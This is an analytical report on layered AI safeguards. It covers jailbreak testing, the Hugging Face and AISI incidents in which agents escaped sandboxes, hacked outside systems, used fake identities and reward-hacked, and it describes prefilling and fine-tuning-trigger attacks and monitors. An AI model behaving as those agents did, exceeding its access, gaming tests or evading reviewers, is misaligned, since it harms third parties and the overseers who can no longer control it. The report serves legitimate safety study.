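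A fixed set of attacks can't replace a live test of the complete service, because real attackers change their approach after a block. But the live test alone doesn't show which layer stopped an attack, so a provider that runs no other test could remove a layer that was stopping most attacks, or keep paying for one that was stopping none.

OpenAI's published results don't show how much its layers of safeguards overlap. OpenAI reports how the model's refusals performed on one set of prompts and how its monitors performed on another, and it tested the complete system with different attacks. Multiplying the failure rates of the refusals and the monitors would therefore only give a guess at the combined rate, even if their failures were independent.

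### Results for the whole stack

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI tested the model and its safeguards together. It replayed old jailbreaks, tried systematic variations of known attacks and ran automated searches for new ones. It judged the cybersecurity results using ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working exploits.

Neither the old cybersecurity jailbreaks nor the variations produced a successful exploit. The searches for new techniques found jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added mitigations for them. One measured part of this work used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one Nvidia A100 chip for almost 23 years. That estimate covers only the model under attack, not the models that attacked it. The attackers could also read Astra's internal reasoning and OpenAI's safeguard policies, which ordinary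 users can't.

OpenAI then gave four private organisations a version of the API that showed them which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. OpenAI rates a jailbreak first by how much prohibited behaviour it unlocks, then by how much it reduces the model's ability to do the task. None of the four found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria.

This is a good result, since the testers had more information than a real attacker would. But the criteria may not count a jailbreak that unlocks very little or makes the model much less capable, so the result doesn't mean that every attempt failed. OpenAI's own searches had also found new jailbreaks, which suggests that the outcome depends on who is searching and what they can see.

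SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested ordinary harmful and harmless requests. With safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the share of harmless requests refused also rose, from 1% to 4.7%, a much larger increase than in OpenAI's own biology test.

The complete system refused 82.9% of SecureBio's requests, while the model alone refused over 97% of OpenAI's biology jailbreaks. These rates are hard to compare because SecureBio decided for itself what the system should refuse, and OpenAI's policy may permit some of those requests. SecureBio has also pointed out that the answers a model does give can vary greatly in risk. The comparison between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra is more useful, but both the model and the safeguards had changed, so the improvement can't all be credited to better refusals.

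Outside testers have defeated layered safeguards before. The UK AI Security Institute found a way past every system it tested, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025). OpenAI has said that the institute found universal jailbreaks against the company's monitoring systems.

### What refusals add when a classifier is off or out of scope

The results for trusted access show more directly what each layer does. Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards for approved security work. OpenAI measured how often each model completed proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a flaw is real. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 5% of them without Blue access and 90% with it, while Astra went from 2.4% to 92%. On tasks that simulate an authorised attack, Blue access raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 8% to 66% and Astra's from 7.4% to 76.9%.

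However, Astra completed only 3.5% of the most advanced requests even with Blue access, almost as few as GPT-5.6 Sol. The outer layers that Blue removes had therefore been blocking most of GPT-5.6 Sol's proof-of-concept work, while the model itself refused nearly all of the advanced work.

This division is partly deliberate. OpenAI's monitors restrict some dual-use help that the model has not been trained to refuse, including large-scale searches for vulnerabilities by people outside the trusted access programme. The company can lift those restrictions for a professional while the model still refuses more dangerous work.

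OpenAI could instead use two classifiers, one for dual-use work and one for the most dangerous requests, and switch off only the first for professionals. That would work if both were accurate and always running, but a mistake in the settings could expose everything at once, whereas a trained refusal stays in place when a classifier fails. Such mistakes do happen, as with the software error in Anthropic's first bug bounty.

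Classifiers also cover only the subjects their provider builds them for. The two-stage monitor OpenAI runs on all Astra conversations checks for biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks. A request for help planning a violent attack could fall outside those categories, and then the model's refusal or some other safeguard has to stop it. Refusals matter more in areas the monitor doesn't cover, and Astra refused 98.3% of the severe violence jailbreaks, about twice as many as GPT-5.6 Sol.

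The argument for dropping refusals is therefore strongest for dual-use requests, which some customers have good reason to make. The provider will want to change its rules for these requests as it learns who those customers are. The argument is much weaker for requests that no customer should be able to make, because nobody benefits from a model that would answer them.

### Refusals that the service can tighten

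Besides using fixed refusals and classifiers, a provider can train a model to adjust what it refuses based on the user. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained Astra so that it can refuse more requests from users flagged as potentially high risk.

The service selects a boundary based on account information, and the model then applies it to the details of the request. In cybersecurity, the stricter boundary rules out most of the dual-use help Astra would normally give. Under the stricter boundary for biology, Astra scored 97.7% for safety on a wider set of dual-use prompts.

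Suppose someone asks Astra whether a flaw in a widely used program is exploitable. If the request comes from an ordinary account, it looks like a programmer deciding what to fix first, and Astra may help. If the account's user has spent the past week trying to chain exploits together, the service can apply the stricter boundary, and Astra should refuse the same question.

The model and the account monitors do this better together than either could alone. The model doesn't have the account's history, and a ban would also stop the user from getting harmless help, such as with a spreadsheet. OpenAI can move an account to a more restrictive configuration or ask the user to apply for trusted access before suspending the account. A false alarm therefore does less harm, which matters because security professionals set off so many of them.

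The provider can change which accounts get the stricter boundary without retraining the model. But it can't freely choose where the boundary lies, because the model learned that in training. If OpenAI wanted Astra to allow one kind of dual-use request and refuse another, and hadn't trained it on that combination, it would probably need more training or an additional classifier. Applying the stricter boundary also depends on identifying the right accounts. An attacker who opens a new account starts with a clean history and the standard boundary, so the standard boundary has to withstand jailbreaks too.

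OpenAI has another safeguard, called safety context, in which the service gathers warning signs from several conversations and passes them to the model. OpenAI tested it on conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals what the user intends. The model still has to recognise what the signs mean and respond in a way that calms the situation.

### The parallel for users under 18

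OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for teenagers. For users known or predicted to be under 18, Astra applies stricter limits in areas such as sexual content, eating disorders, self-harm, graphic violence and dangerous activities. OpenAI has trained Astra not to engage in romantic role play with these users or present itself as a substitute for relationships with real people.

Much of this would be hard to do with a blocking classifier. A teenager who asks about losing weight may need a careful answer and encouragement to talk to a parent or doctor, and a blocked reply would provide neither. The service adds its own protections, such as hiding some sensitive content, suggesting breaks during long sessions and giving parents tools to manage their children's use of ChatGPT.

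For Astra, OpenAI built the age-specific rules into post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six areas OpenAI tested, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. Because OpenAI ran these tests with its protections for under-18s in place and used deliberately difficult cases, the results don't isolate the effect of training or show how often failures happen in ordinary use.

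The weak point is the age prediction. An adult whom the service mistakes for a teenager gets more cautious answers than necessary, and a teenager it mistakes for an adult doesn't get the stricter limits. OpenAI reduces the damage from the second mistake by giving the model some limits that don't depend on age. For example, Astra should not encourage any user to form an exclusive or dependent relationship with it, so a misclassified teenager should still have that protection.

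## Harmful actions the model takes on its own

Refusals, classifiers and account monitoring protect against people who want something harmful from a model. But an agent can also do harm while working on a harmless task for an honest user. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes harms such as gaining substantial unauthorised access, evading security controls and attacking someone else's live system.

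Most cases are less dramatic. OpenAI simulated Astra's work as a coding agent inside the company. One user asked Astra only to debug duplicate notifications, but it extracted a service's secret access token and used it to read Slack messages. Another user wanted an hourly helper to fix failing tests. Astra gave the helper every permission available on its connections to the company's chat, code and task systems, and turned off the approval step.

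### Why misuse safeguards fit badly

An input classifier has no reason to flag a request about duplicate notifications. An output classifier trained to recognise weapons and malware probably won't flag anything either, since reading Slack messages is normal office work. Reading them was wrong here only because the user hadn't permitted it. To detect that, a safeguard has to compare what the agent does with what the user asked for, but users rarely list everything they don't want.

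Banning a hacker's account stops the requests from that account, but account-level enforcement would target the wrong party when the model causes harm on its own. If a host bans a customer whose agent deleted the wrong files, it punishes the victim, and everyone else keeps using the same model. Trusted access doesn't solve the problem, because the host can't predict how an agent will behave by checking a security company's identity. It could even increase the risk, since approved users get a model with fewer blocks.

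Some safeguards outside the model's weights do help. OpenAI's confirmation policy more than halved GPT-5.6 Sol's misaligned outcomes in simulated workplaces. Codex also has an automatic reviewer, a second model that judges certain commands before they run and can block them. A hacking classifier may also catch an unauthorised action that is itself a cyberattack.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test called ExploitGym. In the test, a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working exploit. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes designed to isolate the agents from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, most of the activity came from a research model that the company never intended to release, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

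On July 8, agents gained access to the internet and began leaving each other messages in a shared internal service. They looked online for solutions to their test questions and reasoned that Hugging Face might have them. By July 13, they had run code on 41 of the company's production workers, which process its datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on July 19 and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

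Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes the reasoning of one agent, which described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" but still gave the solution as its goal. Other agents found the messages, judged the hacking unethical and declined to join in. If they ran on the same model as the attackers, that model had only a shallow disposition against hacking outsiders.

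Many agents kept hacking after they had the right answer. They had read that the test also checked how a model found its answer, so they kept looking for a way to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include it, so the extra hacking didn't affect their scores.

OpenAI traced part of this behaviour to training. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, but it can sometimes earn the reward by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without access to the original. It got hold of the original anyway, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI also found that attempts to probe off-limits infrastructure became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model.

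The choice of test tasks made the problem worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may have been impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages.

### Would the production safeguards have prevented it?

The models ran without the cyber safeguards, system prompts and automatic reviewer that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' internal reasoning, but it hadn't applied them to these evaluations. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards its products had at the time would have prevented the incident.

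The tests give this claim some support. The model's tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold with the production system prompt and the software that normally surrounds the model. The automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI checked. OpenAI's misuse safeguards would have flagged the high-risk answers in ExploitGym as unsafe.

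OpenAI had switched the cyber classifiers off to measure how well the models could hack. Leaving them on might have blocked both the attack and the test. The classifiers are therefore good evidence about the safety of the public service, but they don't solve the problem of running such a test safely.

The hundredfold reduction is more useful, though OpenAI calls the experiments behind it preliminary. If the rate of attacks fell from 55% to 0.55%, a thousand runs would still produce five or six attacks on average. In July, the agents shared their discoveries, so one agent's success could help many others.

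OpenAI also says that its monitoring system, as it stood in late August, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. By then the company had improved its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight, so this isn't evidence about the safeguards it had in July.

Someone also has to act on an alert. On June 27, a security tool detected unusual network activity, and staff traced it to agents exchanging messages through the internal service during an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warning signs or failed to act on them.

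METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published their own analysis of the incident. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. Their analysis therefore doesn't independently assess how OpenAI handled the warnings in May and June.

### Unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests

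The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident later that month. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge that tested seven models on simulated networks. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure what the models could do. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

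The most serious case involved an open-source project, which an agent tried to get to include malicious code. The agent created fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it had depended on people being alert.

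Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are a poor basis for ranking the models, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort and later agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

The agents could do this without escaping their sandbox because AISI had given them internet access to download tools. AISI hadn't told them not to use that access on real people. It explained that such an instruction hadn't seemed clearly necessary for models with alignment training. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. But agents also exceeded their limits in runs where they had everything they needed.

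AISI later tested Astra in a simulation of a similar situation, and OpenAI published the results. Astra attacked simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly ruled it out. The clearer rule prevented nearly all of the attacks, but someone had to know it was needed. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected its actions.

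### Testing the model without its safeguards

OpenAI runs its own tests without its system-level safeguards, so they measure how far training alone can reduce this behaviour. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model failed. The first three rows are for the highest reasoning effort.

| Failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked a planted target | 55.4 | 0 |
| Worked around a warning | 64 | 19 |
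| Tried to get past the automatic reviewer after it blocked a command | 5 | 0 |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | 52 | 0 |

The planted targets were decoys around the hardest ExploitGym tasks, and each held a second copy of the answer. Astra solved only 1.3% of the assigned problems but never cheated by attacking them. When OpenAI ran a slightly updated version of the test in September, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 59.6% of runs, and none of the three GPT-6 models did.

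The test with warnings is closer to ordinary work. The model encounters a barrier it should respect, such as an access-denied error. Astra looked for a way around the barrier in almost a fifth of runs. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI thinks its other safeguards would plausibly stop many of the attempts.

OpenAI wrote the tests with warnings and the automatic reviewer after Astra finished training, so Astra couldn't have trained on them. OpenAI also says it didn't build training tasks to match the planted targets, though Astra's training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. The results are therefore some evidence that Astra learned a general disposition to stay within its limits.

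OpenAI cautions that observing no failures does not show that Astra would respect every restriction elsewhere. If a model passes n independent runs without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 1,000 clean runs, that upper limit is 0.3%, or up to 3,000 failures in a million uses. The limit applies only to situations like those tested. AISI's simulation also used difficult hacking tasks, and Astra attacked outside targets in 12% of the runs that had no explicit rule.

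A model may also behave better when it suspects a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found references to being evaluated in Astra's reasoning in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning effort. Because of this and the short time it had for testing, Apollo didn't treat the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work gives a better idea of how often problems occur in ordinary tasks. OpenAI replayed 54,218 past tasks up to the last step, then had each model complete that step with simulated tools. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Astra received 34 serious flags (about one in 1,600 tasks) and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 (about one in 740). At Astra's rate, 100,000 such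 tasks a day would lead to about 63 serious flags. OpenAI warns that customers' work differs from its own, so the rates for customers may be higher or lower.

### Monitoring for unauthorised actions

OpenAI added a misalignment monitor to Astra's public service to catch some of the remaining failures. The monitor reads the agent's chain of thought (its written internal reasoning), its actions, and the conversation's inputs and outputs. It looks for signs that the agent is exceeding the user's instructions, for example by transferring sensitive data without permission or making destructive changes the user didn't request.

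If the monitor detects a potentially severe problem, it can pause or end the conversation. If a ChatGPT or Codex user reviews a paused task and lets it continue, the monitor keeps running. Businesses can have alerts sent to their own security teams.

The monitor's ability to intervene depends on how an application connects to the model. Some API requests aren't linked to earlier ones, so the monitor can check each request and send an alert but can't follow the whole task or pause it. OpenAI doesn't use the monitor on its Chat Completions API, where Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time.

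The monitor runs alongside the agent and doesn't approve each step in advance, so the agent may complete a harmful action before the monitor stops it. Codex's automatic reviewer instead checks the commands it covers before they run. Reviewing every action this way would make the agent slower and more expensive.

False alarms are a problem here too. OpenAI's developer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, says that a flag means somebody should review the agent's actions, but doesn't establish that the agent disobeyed its instructions or that the user broke a rule. OpenAI expects its safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including long tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. An interruption can itself cause damage, for instance by leaving a company's data half moved between systems. The monitor can also miss real problems, so OpenAI advises developers to keep requiring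 human approval for consequential actions.

OpenAI regards the model's own alignment as the main way to prevent unauthorised actions and monitoring as an additional layer. It says there is no substitute for alignment, and it wants future models never to trigger the monitor. OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's because Astra's was often shorter and less likely to reveal misbehaviour.

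### Before the model reaches the public

The safeguards around a public service can't protect against a model running outside it. OpenAI's agents first left messages for each other during training runs in May, two months before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledges that research work, including training and evaluation, often lacks the safeguards it uses in its products. AISI warns that harm may come from agents in internal research or in settings with privileged access, as well as from people who misuse public models.

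A developer can close part of this gap. OpenAI now monitors the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in all training and evaluations that involve tools. For Astra-class models, it also monitors all other internal work with tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. Astra models must pass alignment tests before employees can use them, and their use is restricted at first. In August, OpenAI said a significant number of workloads were still paused until they met its new security requirements.

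Other parts of the gap will remain because a test of how well a model can hack has to run without classifiers that block hacking, and outside testers such as AISI also need access without them. Isolation and monitoring can limit the damage, but the agents in July got past the isolation, and nobody was monitoring their reasoning. Whether an agent attacked an outside company then depended largely on its disposition.

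A provider therefore needs the model to respect its limits before launch, by the time the provider runs the riskiest tests or gives employees access. The model may not have learned this early in training, so isolation and monitoring have to be strongest then. OpenAI is also expanding the training that rewards a model for recognising a broken task and then asking for clarification or stopping.

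## Choosing what to train deeply and what to leave to the service

A deeply trained disposition can still protect people when other safeguards fail or are missing, but most of the public evidence on how to produce one comes from models far smaller than those the big providers sell.

### Refusals that stop after a few words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues found that safety training can act mainly on the start of an answer. They gave 330 harmful requests to the chat version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they forced the base model, which had no safety training, to begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%.

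The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁).

Training can bring this close to zero by reducing only the first factor. The model then looks safe, but its behaviour after the first few tokens is almost unchanged. An attacker can get past those tokens by prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's answer. When the researchers supplied five tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model went on to give harmful content 42.1% of the time, rising to 57.0% with 40 tokens.

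Ordinary safety training gives a model little practice at stopping once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't start explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse. A model that learns from rewards on its own answers rarely starts such an explanation either, because it refuses at once.

Qi and colleagues therefore wrote 256 examples, many of which began with part of a harmful answer and then broke off into a refusal. Training on these, along with ordinary instructions, cut the success rate of prefilling attacks from 42.1% to 2.8% with five prefilled tokens and from 57.0% to 4.5% with 40. The model became only slightly less helpful. The training protected less well against an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to the request, which still worked 18.4% of the time, down from 36.5%.

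*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's activations can show that an answer is harmful even when the model keeps writing it. The signal is clearest when software inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. A host could use this signal as another check without retraining the model. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged form of training that, on average across three models, suppressed harmful text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did.

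### Passing the test without learning the lesson

A disposition can also be shallow because it covers only situations like those in training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could reach its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant always behaved well reduced its misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples (85 million tokens) reduced it to about 1%.

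The researchers matched that last result by training instead on just 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the assistant gives advice. This model also did better on a broader test of behaviour. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never chose blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

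Training a model on near-copies of a test can hide a problem without fixing it. To find out whether a disposition is deep, a provider needs some tests that look nothing like the training data.

### Knowledge the model never learned

A provider can also leave dangerous knowledge out of the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after removing the 8% to 9% of documents that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the documents flagged in the data for the last stage of training and restored about half of them. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

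The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed material but about as well on other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing biology. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps. The attack took only about 17 hours on two GPUs, so computing power would not stop a serious attacker. The researchers think good training data would be harder to get.

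The filter failed when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. A filtered model with web search might therefore use dangerous information that it never learned. Another technique, which disrupts the model's processing of harmful text, largely prevented the model from using such passages. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both trained the model and supplied the text.

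On a hosted model, this weakness can be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could connect a filtered model to a database of dual-use knowledge only when serving trusted users. Anthropic's *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes another approach, which confines such knowledge to parts of the model that the provider can switch on or off. In both cases, the provider decides during training what to separate but can later change who gets access.

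A model that lacks the knowledge needed for a harmful request may try to help and fail, while a model that has it depends on its refusals holding. Filtering training data also seems to work less well for shaping dispositions than for removing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that they were not consistently harder to attack. They tentatively suggest that precise scientific facts come from a few documents, so removing those documents removes the facts. A tendency to be rude or to comply with harmful requests needs no precise knowledge, and a model may even need examples of bad behaviour to learn to avoid it.

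The experiment used multiple-choice questions and similar tests on fairly harmless biology, so it doesn't show how well filtering would prevent real help with a weapon. It also gives little reason to think filtering would work for unauthorised actions, because an agent uses the same commands to delete the wrong files as it does to delete the right ones.

### Teaching a model how AI systems behave

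In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added training text rather than removing it. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data that included about 1% synthetic articles, stories and textbook chapters in which an AI faced a high-stakes decision and made the right choice. They then asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios.

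A model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate to 9%. Filtering out discussion of AI instead reduced it only to 31%, and adding documents about badly behaved AIs raised it to 51%. The researchers had written the added documents around these scenarios, so their second set of questions, which had no matching documents, is a better test. On those questions, the documents about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate from 40% to 6%.

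The difference persisted after later training. After both models went through identical post-training and were asked in a system prompt to behave well, the ordinary model chose badly 34% of the time, while the model trained with good examples did so 9% of the time. The method did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of unsafe examples makes a model behave badly much more widely.

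Each full training run took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, but most of the benefit required far less compute. Adding the documents only in an extra billion tokens at the end of pretraining gave the finished model a misalignment rate of 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when they appeared throughout. If compute rises in proportion to the number of tokens, that extra stage would take roughly 40 GPU-hours.

Other experiments give conflicting evidence on how early to start. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short first-person comments, based on a written set of values, to about 10% of their training documents. Models trained on these comments from the beginning followed the values better than models trained on them only in the final stage of pretraining. They also chose risky actions less often in unfamiliar moral dilemmas, by about 4 percentage points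 for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 19 for one with 3 billion, which had also trained on five times as much text. This reduction in risky choices appeared only when post-training used answers written in the same style as the comments.

Starting this training in the final stage worked at least as well as starting earlier for resisting jailbreaks. When the researchers suppressed the activation pattern associated with refusing, jailbreak resistance collapsed in every version, but the models trained early still did best on the moral dilemmas.

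*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared safety measures that began after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining. Starting at 20% or 60% often gave the most robust models, especially after harmless further training, but starting at 0% made models easier to steer towards safe answers. These studies suggest that a provider can add jailbreak resistance late, while broader values may benefit from an earlier start. However, they used different data and tests, so they don't establish a best time.

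None of these small experiments shows whether the effect would last through the heavy reinforcement learning that large models go through. Kutasov and colleagues provide some evidence that it can. They trained on stories about admirable AIs and on documents about the values that *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out for Anthropic's models. This reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the improvement from this kind of training persisted through reinforcement learning. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to changes ranging from its pretraining data to its grading during reinforcement learning, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

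### When a customer trains a hosted model

A hosted model can lose some of its safety training when a customer fine-tunes it, even if nobody intends harm. Qi and colleagues measured this in Llama 2. The table shows how often the model gave harmful answers before and after fine-tuning on different kinds of data. The last column shows the results for a method they designed to protect the start of each answer.

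| Customer's data | Before (%) | After ordinary fine-tuning (%) | After protected fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 1.5 | 88.9 | 4.6 |
| Harmful examples with a secret trigger, tested with the trigger | 1.7 | 90.9 | 10.9 |
| Summaries of conversations | 1.5 | 23.4 | 3.2 |
| Database queries | 1.5 | 15.4 | 3.2 |
| Maths problems | 1.5 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

The summaries contained nothing harmful, so a filter on the uploaded data would have found nothing to reject. The effect also depends on the model. Google's Gemma, trained on the same summaries, rose only from 1.8% to 2.0%.

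The protected method reduces the training signal when the new model moves too far from the original. For each token, the provider multiplies the signal by

w = 2 / (1 + r^β).

r is how many times as likely the token has become compared with the original model, and β sets the strength of the protection. At the start, r and w are both 1, so training proceeds normally. For the second to fifth tokens of an answer, the researchers set β to 2, so if a token has become ten times as likely, its training signal falls to about 2% of its normal strength. After the fifth token, β is 0.1, and the same change in likelihood leaves the signal at about 89%. The model can still learn the customer's task, but it is much harder to train it to stop opening with a refusal. Performance fell only slightly on most tasks, though Llama 2's accuracy on the maths problems was 37.4% instead of 41.7%.

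A simpler remedy is to mix safety examples into the customer's data. When Minder and colleagues trained their models further on chemistry teaching material, the success rate of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Early safety training gave no clear protection against this. Adding 3,000 safety examples to the 60,000 chemistry examples brought the rate back to about 2%.

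The provider should also test the customised model before serving it, but an ordinary safety test could miss most of the damage, because the altered model gave harmful answers only 7.6% of the time without the secret trigger. The provider's separate classifiers would work as before, but it should retest any activation probe on each customised version. If a customer's training makes an agent less careful about permissions, misuse classifiers may not catch the problem, so the provider needs to find it in its own tests or stop the agent's actions as they happen.

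### The argument for keeping rules revisable

Deep training is most justified where the service's layers don't run or can't act in time. But some rules are likely to be wrong or out of date within months. Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology restrictions by rewriting a classifier, without changing the main model. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and planned to keep adjusting them. If either company had trained all its initial caution into the model, it would have had to train that caution out and then check that nothing else had changed. Such checks should be broad because, as emergent misalignment shows, a narrow change in training can affect unrelated behaviour.

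A simple calculation shows why speed matters. Suppose a rule needs changing at random times, on average once every M months, and each change takes T months to make. The share of the time when at least one change is still outstanding is

1 − e^(−T/M).

If the rule changes every six months on average and retraining takes three months, the model will be out of date about 39% of the time. A classifier that takes three weeks to update will be out of date about 11% of the time, and a system prompt that takes a day to update about 0.5% of the time. If the rule changes once in 20 years, a model that takes three months to retrain will be out of date about 1% of the time.

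The same speed helps against attackers. *Rapid Response*, a 2024 Anthropic project, started from the view that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is hard to achieve. It proposed techniques for quickly blocking a new class of jailbreak after the provider has seen a few examples.

Supporters of deep training can answer that a rule that is easy to edit is also easy to break, as xAI found with Grok's prompt. Developers can quickly fix a mistake in an editable layer only if someone notices it. Slow correction may be acceptable if the alternative is that a single missed request could help someone kill thousands of people.

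The two positions are easier to reconcile if the provider splits a rule into parts. The provider should train the model not to help anyone build a chemical weapon, because that rule is unlikely to change. It should use the service to control which chemistry questions a verified laboratory may ask, because those permissions will change as the provider learns more. OpenAI's adjustable refusal boundary for risky accounts combines training with control through the service.

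### Five gaps at one provider

Suppose a fictional company, Fernhill, is about to release a hosted assistant that can also work as an agent. Testing has found one gap of each of the five kinds:

- **Nerve agent:** the model explains how to scale up production if the user disguises the request as a film script.
- **Flattery:** it praises weak business plans.
- **Fake reviews:** it writes hundreds of hotel reviews under different names for one account, although each request looks ordinary.
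- **Exploits:** it believes anyone who claims to be a penetration tester and writes working exploits for them.
- **Borrowed password:** when it can't open a folder, it searches the user's email for a colleague's password and uses that.

Fernhill judges each gap by six criteria. Severe harm is a reason to use more than one safeguard. Harm that happens quickly is better handled by training the model or by a check that acts before the harm occurs. A service layer can help only if it receives the information it needs, and it is most useful when the rule is likely to change. If false positives are harmful, Fernhill needs a safeguard that can make exceptions or do something milder than blocking. If the model will run anywhere without the service layer, its own disposition has to be good enough there.

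| Gap | Severity | Speed of harm | Can a layer detect it? | Is the rule stable? | Cost of false positives | Used without the layer? | Assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve agent | Extreme | One answer | Usually | Yes | Low | Yes, in internal tests | Both |
| Flattery | Low per answer | Gradual | Yes, but a block is no remedy | Yes | High | Yes, in customers' own applications | Weights |
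| Fake reviews | Low | Days | Yes, across the account | Mostly | Moderate | Rarely | Layer |
| Exploits | High | Hours | Only with an identity check | No | High | Only in supervised tests | Layer |
| Borrowed password | High | Seconds | Partly | Yes | Moderate | Yes, by Fernhill's own staff | Both |

For the nerve agent, Fernhill trains the model to refuse and adds a classifier that checks requests and answers together. Fernhill tests the refusals with the classifier turned off, using disguised requests of kinds left out of training and answers that already begin harmfully. Few users have a good reason to ask for this information, so Fernhill can set a cautious threshold for the classifier.

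Correcting flattery requires better answers, which only the model can write. Fernhill therefore trains the model on examples that explain why honest criticism helps the user, then tests it on poems and job applications as well as business plans. Until the new version is ready, Fernhill uses a line in the system prompt to request candid feedback. It plans to drop that line later because customers who write their own prompts may leave it out.

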